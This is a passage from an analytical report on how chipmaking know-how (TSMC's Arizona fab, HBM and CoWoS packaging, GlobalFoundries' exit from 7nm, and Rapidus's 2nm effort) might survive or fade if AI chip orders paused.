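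These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost gap. Over 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, so the overseas fabs might bring in about 10% of revenue. If they lower the overall margin by 2.5 points, the Taiwanese fabs would have a margin of about 70% and the overseas fabs about 45%. For each dollar of sales, the overseas fabs would then spend 55 cents on making chips and the Taiwanese fabs 30 cents, a ratio of about 1.8. If the overseas share of revenue were only 5%, the ratio would be about 2.7.

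Both ratios are crude because they assume that TSMC charges the same prices everywhere, and they mix Phoenix with sites that make much simpler chips. They also include the cost of starting up new lines, which is high anywhere. TSMC expected the start of N2 production to reduce its margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026, more than all its new overseas fabs together.

If yields in Phoenix really are normal, most of the plant's extra cost must come from things other than a lack of know-how, such as new buildings and machines, wages, and materials shipped from Asia. WaferTech's margins suggest that some of this extra cost will remain after the engineers have learned everything they need.

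### Why hard to move does not mean quick to fade

The delays at TSMC's Arizona plant are no evidence about how fast a working team's skill would fade. A company that moves know-how to a new place has to create it among people and suppliers who never had it, whereas know-how is lost when the people who have it forget, leave or stop working together. While TSMC was looking for installers in Phoenix, its engineers in Taiwan were running the same process as well as ever.

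The reasons know-how is hard to move may also make it last longer. Like the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, a fab holds much of its know-how in its tools and organisation. TSMC had to put these together from nothing in Phoenix, but in Taiwan they would still be there to help new engineers in the first years of a pause. Know-how would be at risk later, if so many teams and suppliers had broken up that TSMC had to assemble them again.

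A pause would put some skills at more risk than others. Fab construction, which caused most of the trouble in Phoenix, is the skill chipmakers would use least. If a chipmaker lost half its N3 orders, it would not need another N3 fab for years. TSMC's contractors are well practised now because the company is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. After five years without such work, many of the specialists would have moved to other industries. Chipmakers could then run their existing lines perfectly and still take as long to expand as TSMC did in Arizona.

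TSMC succeeded at running a process in Phoenix. The two years from the first machines to volume production are a useful estimate of how long a new site needs with an experienced company's support. A fab that had only stood idle would already have its machines and might restart sooner, but it would still need at least the six to fourteen weeks that Samsung and Renesas needed after their accidents.

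That estimate holds only while there are working fabs to learn from. TSMC could send Phoenix trainees to its fabs in Taiwan, bring engineers over from them, and compare wafers from the two sites. Patel and colleagues think that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades. They show no calculation, and decades may be too long, but a company without a working fab to copy would clearly need far more than two years. During a worldwide pause, keeping even one line making phone processors would preserve a working example for the others to copy.

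Kim similarly argues that a country with no fabs loses its know-how, which Kim calls "capability", while a country with even one fab has a head start because people there already know how to make something. Kim adds that approving a particular chip for production at a particular fab takes two to three years. A line that had made only phone processors during a pause might therefore need a long time to deliver a new AI accelerator, even with excellent yields.

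TSMC developed the first Phoenix fab's process in Taiwan, so the fab did not test whether its engineers could develop a new one. The research centre TSMC plans for Arizona has not opened yet. N2 will reach Phoenix years after it entered production in Taiwan, so the local engineers will again start with a process that others have debugged. Japan's attempt to regain leading-edge production bears more directly on whether a country can recover that ability after a long absence.

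### What a fall in orders would do to Phoenix

An AI pause would first set back the fabs that TSMC has not yet built. When investors asked in July 2026 for a timetable for the new Arizona fabs, C.C. Wei said that "the schedule will depend on the market situation". The second fab's schedule has already changed with demand. TSMC postponed it after the 2023 slump and then, Focus Taiwan reports, moved production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner.

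If a pause began in 2027, that fab would have new N3 machines and a team trained to use them, but little or no production experience. N3 is the node that depends most on AI orders. TSMC could leave the lines idle or move the machines to Taiwan, and the team would then disperse before it had learned much.

The first fab is safer because Apple uses it. But in a slump, TSMC would have spare capacity in Taiwan, where it can make the same chips more cheaply, so it would save money by filling those lines first. TSMC treated an American site as more expendable in 2001, when it laid off workers only at WaferTech.

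Politics might protect the Phoenix plant this time. Patel and colleagues argue that the real customers for TSMC's overseas fabs are governments that want chips made closer to home, and the Department of Commerce presents the July expansion as a result of a trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC might keep an expensive American fab busy to avoid a quarrel with Washington, even if that left a cheaper line in Taiwan underused.

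Without such protection, the Phoenix plant could lose its expertise quickly. The engineers on loan from Taiwan would go home, and many of the Americans could find work at Intel. Suppliers that were waiting for a third fab would have no reason to come, so costs would stay high and the site would be harder to revive. Chipmakers would still know how to make N4 and N3 chips as long as the Taiwanese fabs kept running, but more of that knowledge would be concentrated in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a war would do more harm.

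## Memory and packaging made almost only for AI

Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators use about 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging, so phone orders would do far less to maintain the skills needed to make them than to maintain the skills on TSMC's wafer lines. However, making parts for phones and PCs requires some of the same skills, and HBM survived for years as an unpopular niche product.

### Building an HBM stack

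HBM starts as ordinary DRAM. The same production lines make both, according to *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026). *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the steps a memory maker adds to produce HBM. Etching machines cut narrow holes into the silicon, and other machines fill them with metal to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The maker then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds away its back until the ends of the connections appear, and puts tiny metal contacts on both faces. Researchers who built a test version for *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) ground their wafers to 50 micrometres, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper.

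Next the maker cuts the wafers into chips and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, a chip that controls the stack and communicates with the processor. SK Hynix's newest generation, HBM4, has more than 20,000 vertical connections in a stack 0.775 mm high, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Manufacturers bond the chips in two main ways. Samsung and Micron have put a film between the chips and bonded each layer separately with heat and pressure. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once, then injects a liquid that hardens between the chips. Its method is faster, but very thin chips tend to warp, and SK Hynix had to improve the process before it could stack twelve chips.

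One bad bond can spoil a whole stack. If each bond succeeds with probability p and the stack has n memory chips above the base die, the share of good stacks is pⁿ.

| Success rate of each bond | 8 chips | 12 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Real losses grow faster than this as stacks get taller, because slight tilts that would be harmless in one layer add up over many.

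Even so, Patel and colleagues think makers lose more yield earlier, while they are still processing the wafers. DRAM has to refresh its contents constantly, which takes a lot of power, and all the power for the upper chips comes up through the vertical connections. A memory chip that would work well in a phone might therefore be useless near the top of a stack. For its HBM3E generation, SK Hynix used almost six times as many vertical connections and reduced one of the voltage losses by up to 75%.

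### Joining the stacks to a processor

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC first makes an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries wiring but no transistors. It uses an interposer because an HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor beside it, too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks on the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the board.

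The interposer is hard to make because it is so large. A lithography machine can pattern at most 26 by 33 mm at once, and the H100's processor nearly fills that area by itself. TSMC therefore prints several patterns side by side and joins them. In 2023 Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC could make interposers 3.5 times that limit, but that much larger ones might crack or peel apart because they are only 100 micrometres thick. For larger packages TSMC developed a version called CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a cheaper organic layer.

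Failures at this stage are expensive. If each of the seven parts of an H100 package had a 99% chance of attaching properly, only about 93% of the packages would work, and each failure would waste a processor and six memory stacks. SK Hynix tests every stack before it leaves the factory, but the stack must still survive the heat and mechanical stress of later assembly. An SK Hynix vice president said in The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "The Secret to Being No.1 in HBM is Know-how"* that customers demand extremely high quality because one faulty memory chip can ruin a $70,000 accelerator system. Samsung spent years trying to meet that standard.

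### Samsung's early lead and late return

SK Hynix and AMD developed HBM for gaming graphics cards and brought it to market in 2015. Samsung overtook them within months. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025), Samsung began mass production of the second generation, HBM2, in January 2016, and Nvidia's first accelerator with HBM used only Samsung's. SK Hynix's own HBM2, which used several ambitious techniques, failed customers' tests. Its HBM team became an undesirable posting, and Myeong-jae Park, the head of HBM design, recalled in an interview with SK Hynix's newsroom that people openly called the department "somewhere off the beaten path".

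But the market was small, and KED Global's *Samsung establishes HBM team to up AI chip production yields* reports that Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019 because it expected little growth. Samsung does not seem to have confirmed this. It still stayed in the business, and JPMorgan put its share of the HBM market at 40% in 2024, behind SK Hynix's 55%.

SK Hynix kept going and set up a task force from several departments for the next generation, HBM2E. Gyujei Lee, its head of packaging development, told SK Hynix's newsroom that the new packaging method the company first chose proved unreliable. The company switched to the melt-and-inject method, which it was already developing. In June 2022 it began mass production of HBM3 for Nvidia's H100, and a year later it had more than 95% of the HBM3 market.

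Samsung set up a 100-person task force in January 2024 and a second HBM team in March. At the time, analysts put its HBM3 yield at 10% to 20%, compared with 60% to 70% at SK Hynix, according to DIGITIMES. In May Samsung replaced the head of its chip business and denied reports that its HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption (진 (2024), in *Samsung denies HBM test failure reports, stock plunges*). The new head, Jun Young-hyun, created a dedicated HBM development team in July and in October publicly apologised for the division's results. ICT Business' *Samsung Reorganized Its Memory Business Unit* reports that Nvidia did not approve Samsung's HBM3E until the third quarter of 2025, a year after it approved SK Hynix's.

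The next generation went much better. Samsung (2026) announced in February that it had begun mass production of HBM4, with stable yields and no redesign. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung might overtake SK Hynix in 2027.

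### Lost staff or weaker memory chips

It is not clear that Samsung broke up a team, forgot how to make HBM and needed six years to relearn it. Nor is there good evidence for a further rumour that the team had moved to SK Hynix and given it the lead. SK Hynix denied the rumour, according to TrendForce's *Rumors Hint at Samsung Losing HBM Edge Due to Talent Shift* (2024), and Park said that nobody had joined its HBM design group from a competitor at the time. However, both denials come from the company with the most to lose if the rumour were true.

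The technical explanations seem stronger. *From leader to follower* (Jin, 2024) reports that Samsung was making HBM3E with an older generation of DRAM than SK Hynix. Samsung's matching generation, called 1b, reportedly had a significantly lower yield than SK Hynix's. That is a weakness in ordinary memory, and an HBM team would not have been responsible for it. Samsung's film method of bonding reportedly caused trouble too. If every loss had come from bonding stacks of eight chips, the reported HBM3 yields would imply that about 95% of SK Hynix's bonds succeeded, compared with about 79% of Samsung's.

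Management also played a part. In August 2024 Jun told staff to stop "hiding or avoiding problems" and to break down the barriers between departments, according to Fortune (2024). *A rigid hierarchy and risk-averse culture are driving a quiet exodus* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites an engineer who left Samsung for SK Hynix in 2023 as saying that coworkers routinely played down defects to avoid blame. A company that works this way would learn slowly even if it kept all its experts, because yield learning depends on people reporting what went wrong.

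Samsung's recovery supports the same conclusion. The Korean report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) attributes it to 1c, a newer generation of DRAM than its rivals used, and to a base die from Samsung's own 4-nanometre line. Both draw mainly on general chipmaking skill. Samsung had dissolved its separate HBM team again in November 2025, three months before it announced HBM4 production. *Samsung Electronics moves HBM team back under DRAM division after one year* (AJP, 2025) reports that the staff went to the DRAM design team. So disbanding a team on paper matters little if its members keep working on the product, though nobody has published how many of the 2019 team kept working on HBM.

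Samsung probably lost some HBM skill after 2019, or at least stopped adding to it while SK Hynix learned quickly. But its lag is better evidence of the effects of underinvestment and a weak underlying process than of how fast people forget.

Micron entered the HBM market late and took six to eight years to become a major supplier, although it already knew how to make DRAM and had worked on stacking. It backed a rival kind of stacked memory until 2018, and in mid-2023 it still could not make the best grade of HBM2E successfully. It skipped HBM3, had about 5% of the market in 2024 and reached 21% in early 2026.

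### Which skills have other uses

Losing AI orders would affect the skills behind HBM and CoWoS very unevenly.

| Skill | Other products that use it | Practice left without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making DRAM cells | Phones, PCs, servers | Nearly all |
| Thinning chips and stacking them | Phone memory, flash storage | Most |
| Plating, moulding and fine wiring in packages | Phone processors | Most |
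| Bonding chips directly, without solder | Stacked PC processors, sensors | A good deal |
| Making interposers several times the normal size limit | Some network and supercomputer chips | Little |
| Bonding 12 or 16 chips through vertical connections | Very few | Very little |

Know-how for making memory cells is the safest. In *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis*, TechInsights expects a single new generation of DRAM to serve HBM, graphics cards and phones. Making phone memory also preserves some skill in handling thin chips. SK Hynix has packed 16 DRAM chips into one phone memory package and mass-produced flash memory with 16 layers. But these packages connect the chips with fine wires at the edges, so making them gives no practice with vertical connections.

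TSMC's packaging staff would have more to do. TSMC packages Apple's phone processors with a method called InFO, which spreads a chip's connections over a wider area using thin layers of wiring. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that InFO shares several steps with CoWoS, including plating, grinding, moulding and placing the chips, and that TSMC could use some of its idle phone capacity for CoWoS. Other companies also know much of the work. Chiam and colleagues report that ASE and Amkor, two packaging specialists, have taken on CoWoS work, and that Intel's alternative is winning AI customers.

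PC processors would keep a different method in use, called hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips without solder. TSMC stacks extra memory directly on some AMD processors with a technique called SoIC, which can use hybrid bonding. *YAP+* (2025) lists advanced sensors among hybrid bonding's other uses. SK Hynix considers it the way to build stacks of 20 or more chips. A pause might therefore preserve hybrid bonding, which future HBM needs, better than the method used in HBM today, although joining two layers is much easier than joining twenty.

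The skill most at risk is troubleshooting across companies. In 2017 Samsung's HBM had problems in chips for Google, and TSMC refused to let Samsung investigate in its plant. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that such disputes could cause delays of up to six months while each side blamed the other. SK Hynix, TSMC and Nvidia have since learned to solve these problems together, but orders for phone parts would give them little reason to keep doing it. Samsung's wider range of customers would not help much. *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (Nam, 2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia will take only 35% of Samsung's HBM in 2027, but the other buyers it lists are Google, Amazon and AMD, which also want it for AI.

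### Turning HBM lines back to ordinary memory

Memory makers could move most of their HBM production to ordinary DRAM without much new equipment. An HBM line is a DRAM line with extra machines for vertical connections and bumps, so the maker would change the chip design and skip the extra steps. *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM* (Chee, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Samsung was already considering this because ordinary memory had become so profitable. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* puts the capacity involved at about 80,000 wafers a month, nearly half of the 170,000 that TrendForce (2025) gives for Samsung's HBM production at the time. Lines can evidently be converted in the other direction too, since TrendForce also describes a plan to raise HBM capacity to 250,000 wafers by the end of 2026, partly by converting existing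 lines.

Each wafer would then produce much more memory. HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, mainly because its vertical connections take up space and its yield is lower. One of SK Hynix's ordinary chips held 85% more data in a given area than its HBM3. The remaining factor of about 1.6 would fit an HBM yield about 60% as high as that of ordinary memory. Analysts reported a similar yield for SK Hynix's HBM3, although the comparison is rough because the two chips were of different types.

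The ratio is also rising. Micron puts it at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026), and Chiam and colleagues expect nearly four with HBM4. Moving all HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM would increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 40% at a ratio of four, compared with about 30% at a ratio of three.

So much extra memory would help phone makers, but prices would probably collapse just as the memory companies lost their AI customers. These companies might then cut output and postpone new processes, as Micron did in the 2023 slump. Engineers who make memory cells would still have plenty of wafers to learn from, but the people and machines that build the stacks would be almost idle.

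### One year and five years without AI orders

A one-year stop would probably do little lasting harm. A rough estimate from the learning formula is that making HBM and CoWoS packages would cost about 15% more after a year if 10% of orders remained and companies forgot as fast as Lockheed did. Most of the engineers could work on phone memory or phone packaging in the same companies and return afterwards. SK Hynix's internal tests of HBM once took five months per cycle, and customers would want to run their own tests too, so it seems reasonable to guess that output would take six months to a year to return to normal after a restart.

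History gives some support for this. SK Hynix's HBM team survived several years of weak demand and then took the lead, and TSMC kept CoWoS going for years with almost no orders. But both companies were still making the product, and even a short complete stop would be harder on them.

A five-year stop would probably destroy much of the skill of building tall stacks and very large packages. By the same formula, costs would rise by about 75%, but the formula accounts only for gradual forgetting, not for suppliers closing. Hanmi, a Korean company, has had a near monopoly on the machines that bond HBM. In April 2025 it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's fabs in a dispute over orders. Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanmi could hardly keep those engineers for five years if nobody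 was buying or using the machines.

After five years the memory makers would also have moved to newer generations of DRAM, so they would have to design a new HBM instead of restarting the old one. Samsung took about two years from its first task force in 2024 to mass production of HBM4, and it had never stopped making HBM. Micron, which started further back, took at least six years. Recovery might therefore take two to six years, most likely in the lower half of that range because the makers would have their old designs and test records. Ordinary DRAM and phone packaging would have continued throughout.

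The one-year estimate is fairly secure, but the five-year estimate is much less secure because the industry has never stopped making HBM all at once. Samsung and Micron could buy proven machines and aim at a product that SK Hynix was already selling, which nobody could do after a worldwide stop. A large chipmaker could afford to keep a few hundred engineers practicing, so much would also depend on whether managers expected orders to return.

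## Companies that stopped making leading-edge chips

Samsung fell behind in HBM but never stopped making it. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, and Japan's makers of logic chips (processors and similar chips, not memory) stopped developing new processes. GlobalFoundries stopped in 2018 and has not resumed. The Japanese companies stopped around 2010, and since 2022 a new company, Rapidus, has been trying to bring Japan back to the leading edge with public money and technology from IBM. In both cases, the companies kept running older fabs but lost the ability to introduce a new node.

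### Why GlobalFoundries gave up 7 nanometres

GlobalFoundries began in 2009, when AMD spun off its factories. It had trouble developing new processes, and in 2014 it dropped its own 14-nanometre process and licensed Samsung's. The next year it took over IBM's chip factories and many of IBM's process engineers, who gave it a better chance of developing a 7-nanometre process itself.

*Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing* (Shen, 2016) reports that chips made with the new process would fit more than twice as many circuits into a given area and run 30% faster. The plan was fairly cautious, since engineers would reuse many tools and steps from the 14-nanometre process and print the patterns with the older kind of light, leaving EUV for later. Globalfoundries hoped to sell the process for phones, data centres, networking and deep learning.

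In August 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre programme "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Tom Caulfield, its new chief executive, said that designing a chip for a new node had become so expensive that most customers wanted to get more use out of the nodes they already knew, so fewer were moving to the newest (IEEE Spectrum, *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*). Gary Patton, the head of technology, said the process was not in trouble. The company would probably have said so even if it were, but the financial explanation is believable because GlobalFoundries lost more than $1 billion every year from 2018 to 2020.

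AMD, GlobalFoundries' most important customer, had already chosen TSMC for its first 7-nanometre server processor and graphics chip. After GlobalFoundries announced that it would stop developing its 7-nanometre process, AMD moved the rest of its 7-nanometre products to TSMC too, according to *GlobalFoundries ceases all development on 7nm process* (Connatser, 2018).

The learning curve makes it hard for a smaller foundry to stay at the leading edge. If GlobalFoundries had made an eighth as many 7-nanometre wafers as TSMC, it would have been three doublings behind, and at a learning rate of 20% its costs would have been almost twice as high (1/0.8³ is about 1.95). Learning from TSMC through shared suppliers and customers could have narrowed the difference, but GlobalFoundries would still have had to sell at roughly TSMC's prices. Intel made a similar calculation when it warned in 2025 that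 it might drop its 14A process.

An AI pause could therefore reduce the number of companies at the leading edge before it harmed TSMC's skills. If orders shrank, the companies with the least volume would have the strongest reason to stop.

### What happened to the staff, machines and patents

GlobalFoundries cut about 5% of its workforce. It said that many of its top engineers would move to the 14-nanometre process and its improved 12-nanometre version, to add features such as radio circuits, built-in memory and lower power use. Most of the people who had worked on 7 nanometres could therefore stay with the company, but they no longer practised that work. Some left anyway, including Patton, who joined Intel at the end of 2019.

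The company had bought two EUV machines for its fab in New York state and no longer had a use for them. Most of the other equipment was easier to redeploy, because the tools planned for 7-nanometre chips could also make 14-nanometre chips.

GlobalFoundries' patents kept their value better than anything else it had. In August 2019 it sued TSMC for infringing 16 of them. The companies settled two months later by licensing each other's existing patents and any they filed over the next ten years. GlobalFoundries may therefore legally use much of TSMC's patented technology, but it still cannot make a 7-nanometre chip. A patent describes a method but leaves out most of what an engineer needs to get a good yield from it.

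Leaving the leading edge did no obvious harm to the rest of GlobalFoundries' business. It made a profit of about $1 billion on revenue of $7.4 billion in 2023, helped by the chip shortage of the preceding years. Its fabs still run the processes they ran in 2018, along with several newer versions. IBM suffered more, because it had been counting on GlobalFoundries to make its next server processors and had to turn to Samsung. IBM sued GlobalFoundries for breach of contract in 2021, and they settled in January 2025.

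GlobalFoundries has not announced another attempt at 7 nanometres. TSMC has introduced its N5, N3 and N2 processes since 2018. If only experience with the preceding generation helps, as Cabral and Leiblein's results suggest, experience with 12 nanometres would do very little to help a company make 2-nanometre chips.

### How Japan left

Japanese companies sold about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s. By the 2000s NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba and Panasonic were each paying to develop processes mainly for their own products, and none had enough volume to justify the cost. In 2009 Fujitsu arranged for TSMC to make its 40-nanometre chips. In 2010 Renesas, which combined the logic businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, decided to have foundries make its chips from the 28-nanometre generation onward. Toshiba turned to Samsung for its most advanced chips the same year.

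A lot of chipmaking skill stayed in Japan. Renesas kept making chips for cars, Kioxia (then part of Toshiba) made flash memory, and Sony became the leading maker of image sensors. Japanese suppliers remained at the leading edge because they could sell to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Tokyo Electron, for example, makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV.

But nobody in Japan was still using these machines and materials to develop new logic processes. In 2024, TSMC opened a fab in Kumamoto with processes of 12 to 28 nanometres. These were the most advanced logic processes in the country, though TSMC had begun making 28-nanometre chips in Taiwan in 2011.

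### Rapidus and its borrowed process

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and Kioxia, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. Japanese chipmakers had stopped at 40 nanometres, so Rapidus had to skip about seven nodes. Japan's engineers had missed the introduction of FinFETs, the use of EUV in production, and the change to gate-all-around transistors.

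Rapidus started from a process developed by IBM. IBM gave its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015 but continued process research in Albany, New York, where it made a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021. Rapidus agreed in December 2022 to develop the process further with IBM, and sent about 150 engineers to Albany to learn it. Envisioning's *Rapidus 2nm Chip Manufacturing* also lists imec, a Belgian research centre, as a partner.

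Some of what Rapidus learned in Albany may have come from the programme that GlobalFoundries abandoned. GlobalFoundries sued IBM in 2023, alleging that IBM had passed secrets from their joint research to Rapidus and Intel. IBM denied it, and the January 2025 settlement also ended this case, so no court ruled on the allegation. The dispute shows how know-how can outlast a company's exit if a research partner continues the work.

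Rapidus's early recruits were mostly veterans of Japanese chipmakers, and their average age was reportedly about 50. Someone who was 50 in 2023 was 37 in 2010, when Renesas gave up on new nodes. These engineers could not have known how to make a gate-all-around transistor, but they had brought new processes into production before, and Hatch and Dyer's results suggest that this kind of experience is hard to hire from elsewhere. The president, Atsuyoshi Koike, had run a pioneering fab for 300 mm wafers in Japan around 2000. The chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, used to run Tokyo Electron.

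If Japan had waited another fifteen years, nearly all of these people would have retired.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Rapidus begins |
| December 2022 | Agreement with IBM |
| September 2023 | Construction starts in Chitose, Hokkaido |
| April 2025 | Trial line starts |
| July 2025 | First 2-nanometre transistors work |
| Early 2026 | First customers receive a design kit |
| November 2026 | Reports that the line cannot make a working type of memory |
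| December 2026 | Rapidus postpones its chips for AI data centres |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Target for the first standard chips |
| April 2028 or later | Target for AI chips |

### Working transistors are not yet working chips

In July 2025, about three months after its line started running, Rapidus announced that it had made 2-nanometre transistors and begun to measure their electrical properties (Rapidus 2025). DIGITIMES reported that the devices passed their first tests on 10 July. Koike would not tell reporters how many of the chips worked, according to the Taipei Times. A year later, Tom's Hardware noted that Rapidus had still not published a yield.

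The next hurdle was SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory built into every processor. In November 2026, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Rapidus could not yet make working SRAM. It had needed to do so reliably by the summer to meet its production target, so it was at least several months late. Dust and other particles in the clean room were also causing trouble. Rapidus declined to discuss technical details but said an outside expert panel had found in September that its research was progressing.

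*Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) also describes memory cells as considerably harder to make than transistors. Part of the reason is that an advanced processor needs hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip has N cells and each fails with probability q, the chance that all of them work is (1 − q)^N, or approximately exp(−qN). For 300 million cells, this gives the following results.

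| Cells that fail | Faulty cells on an average chip | Chips with no faulty cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | almost none |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.03 | 97% |

Designers include spare cells to replace a few bad ones, so a real chip can tolerate more failures than this. But engineers can test a thousand transistors, find that they all work, and still know almost nothing about faults that affect one cell in a hundred million. The transistors in a cell must also match each other closely, or the cell may lose its bit. A large block of SRAM is the first real test of whether the fab can repeat a transistor design that worked in a prototype.

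TSMC's 28-nanometre process took about two years to go from working test memories to volume production, and its A14 process is on a similar schedule. If Rapidus got its SRAM working early in 2027 and then moved as fast as TSMC, it would reach volume production in early 2029, about a year after its target.

### The delay of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus said it would start production in stages. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report from Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper. Rapidus had planned to offer two process design kits, the files and rules customers need to design chips for a particular process. One was for standard chips, such as those in cars and robots, and the other was for AI data centre chips. The standard chips are still due by March 2028, but the AI chips will come in the following fiscal year or later.

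Rapidus delayed mass production of its leading-edge chips because AI was advancing so quickly that chip designers kept asking for better specifications, a company spokesperson said, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). This is probably part of the explanation, because the high-performance kit uses more complex circuits, and TSMC also starts with easier products.

It can't be the whole explanation. Global Times (2026), in *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货*, cites Nikkei as reporting that Rapidus was well behind in improving its memory cells, had not solved all the problems of stable production, and would need time to raise its yield even after production began. Both kinds of chip use the same 2-nanometre process and need SRAM memory cells, so the problem threatens the standard chips as well. A small production run by March 2028 still looks possible, but volume production at a good yield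 by then does not look likely.

An AI pause would stop AI companies from raising their requirements, and the standard chips that Rapidus plans to make first are mostly for other uses. But Rapidus would lose its most promising customers. In August, Koike called demand for AI chips a "powerful tailwind", according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Rapidus's 2nm Strategy* (2026). Rapidus wants to charge more than its rivals for very fast delivery, which suits a company racing to release an AI accelerator much better than it suits a carmaker.

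### What the return costs

The Japanese government is paying for nearly all of this. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) reports that the government approved another 631.5 billion yen in April 2026, bringing its support to about 2.4 trillion yen, or about $15 billion at the exchange rate in Argus' *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). The Global Times puts the ceiling on government support at 3 trillion yen (about $19 billion), which is about 18 times the 167.6 billion yen (about $1.1 billion) that it says 32 private companies have invested.

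This private caution fits the reasons GlobalFoundries gave for leaving. Investors who doubted that a third or fourth foundry could earn back the cost of 7 nanometres have even less reason to fund a newcomer at 2 nanometres. Japan's government, by contrast, will support Rapidus until the company can pay its own way, because advanced chips matter for economic security, according to Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister. An AI pause would weaken that case for funding less than it would weaken the commercial one, although voters might tire of subsidising a factory that had little to sell.

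The money would buy a fairly small operation. DIGITIMES reports that Rapidus plans to process 6,000 wafers a month at the start and about 25,000 a month after a year. If output rose steadily, Rapidus would process about 186,000 wafers in its first year, roughly what TSMC's N3 lines now process in a month. On the ordinary learning curve, Rapidus would fall further behind TSMC every month.

Rapidus hopes to make up for this by learning more from each wafer. Many machines in an ordinary fab process wafers in batches, so engineers can't always tell what happened to a particular one. Rapidus will process every wafer individually and use AI models to search the data for causes of defects. Engineers could also try 50 furnace temperatures on 50 wafers, instead of the one temperature they can try when all 50 go through the furnace together.

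Tom's Hardware notes that with this method some machines process fewer wafers per hour, the equipment is more expensive, and each chip may take longer to make. The method could still be worthwhile for a small fab with a lot to learn. It would also be useful to a chipmaker that had lost orders in a pause and had time to experiment. There is no way to tell how much it helps until Rapidus publishes a yield.

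### Can money and a partner close the gap?

Rapidus also gives some support to the view that lost know-how is fairly easy to replace. It started with no fab and no process of its own, and within three years of its founding it had built a clean room, installed EUV machines and made working 2-nanometre transistors. The trial line started only 19 months after construction of the fab began. TechSpot's *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* called the company "a real participant in the advanced-node race". Even the insiders who described the trouble with SRAM thought Rapidus might succeed after a delay of several years.

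If Japan reached volume production in 2030, it would have crossed a gap of seven nodes in eight years. Patel and colleagues' estimate that rebuilding advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades would then look too pessimistic, at least for a country that still had good suppliers and a foreign partner.

Rapidus itself is much more ambitious. TrendForce's *Rapidus Accelerates 1nm Push, Reportedly Targets Six-Month Gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that the company's technology chief aims to be only about six months behind TSMC at 1 nanometre. TSMC began 2-nanometre (N2) production in late 2025, so Rapidus will be more than two years behind at 2 nanometres even if it meets its current target. To reach the six-month goal, it would have to close most of that gap while TSMC kept advancing.

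Defect density would show which view is right. The following table uses Murphy's formula, because the simple formula is too harsh on large chips.

| Defect density (per cm²) | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | A process with a similar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 32% | 1% | Early N5 test chips |
| 0.36 | 71% | 11% | Intel's 18A in November 2026, if its chips are about 1 cm² |
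| 0.10 | 91% | 47% | N5 soon after volume production began |

To support the optimistic view, Rapidus would need a defect density of about 0.4 or lower on complete chips, including all their SRAM, within roughly a year of starting production. That would be good enough for car and robot chips, but making large AI chips at a reasonable cost would require a density much closer to 0.1. The figure should be an average over thousands of wafers, since almost any trial line can produce one good wafer. If the density was still around 1 in 2029, the July 2025 transistors would have shown only that Rapidus could reproduce IBM's laboratory work.

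IBM kept a first-rate research team in Albany for more than a decade without running a production fab, which suggests that process research can continue through a pause in production. But IBM made its 2-nanometre test chip in 2021, and more than five years later nobody was selling a chip made with that process. IBM's researchers could still design transistors, but their work had not taught them how to make billions of them reliably.

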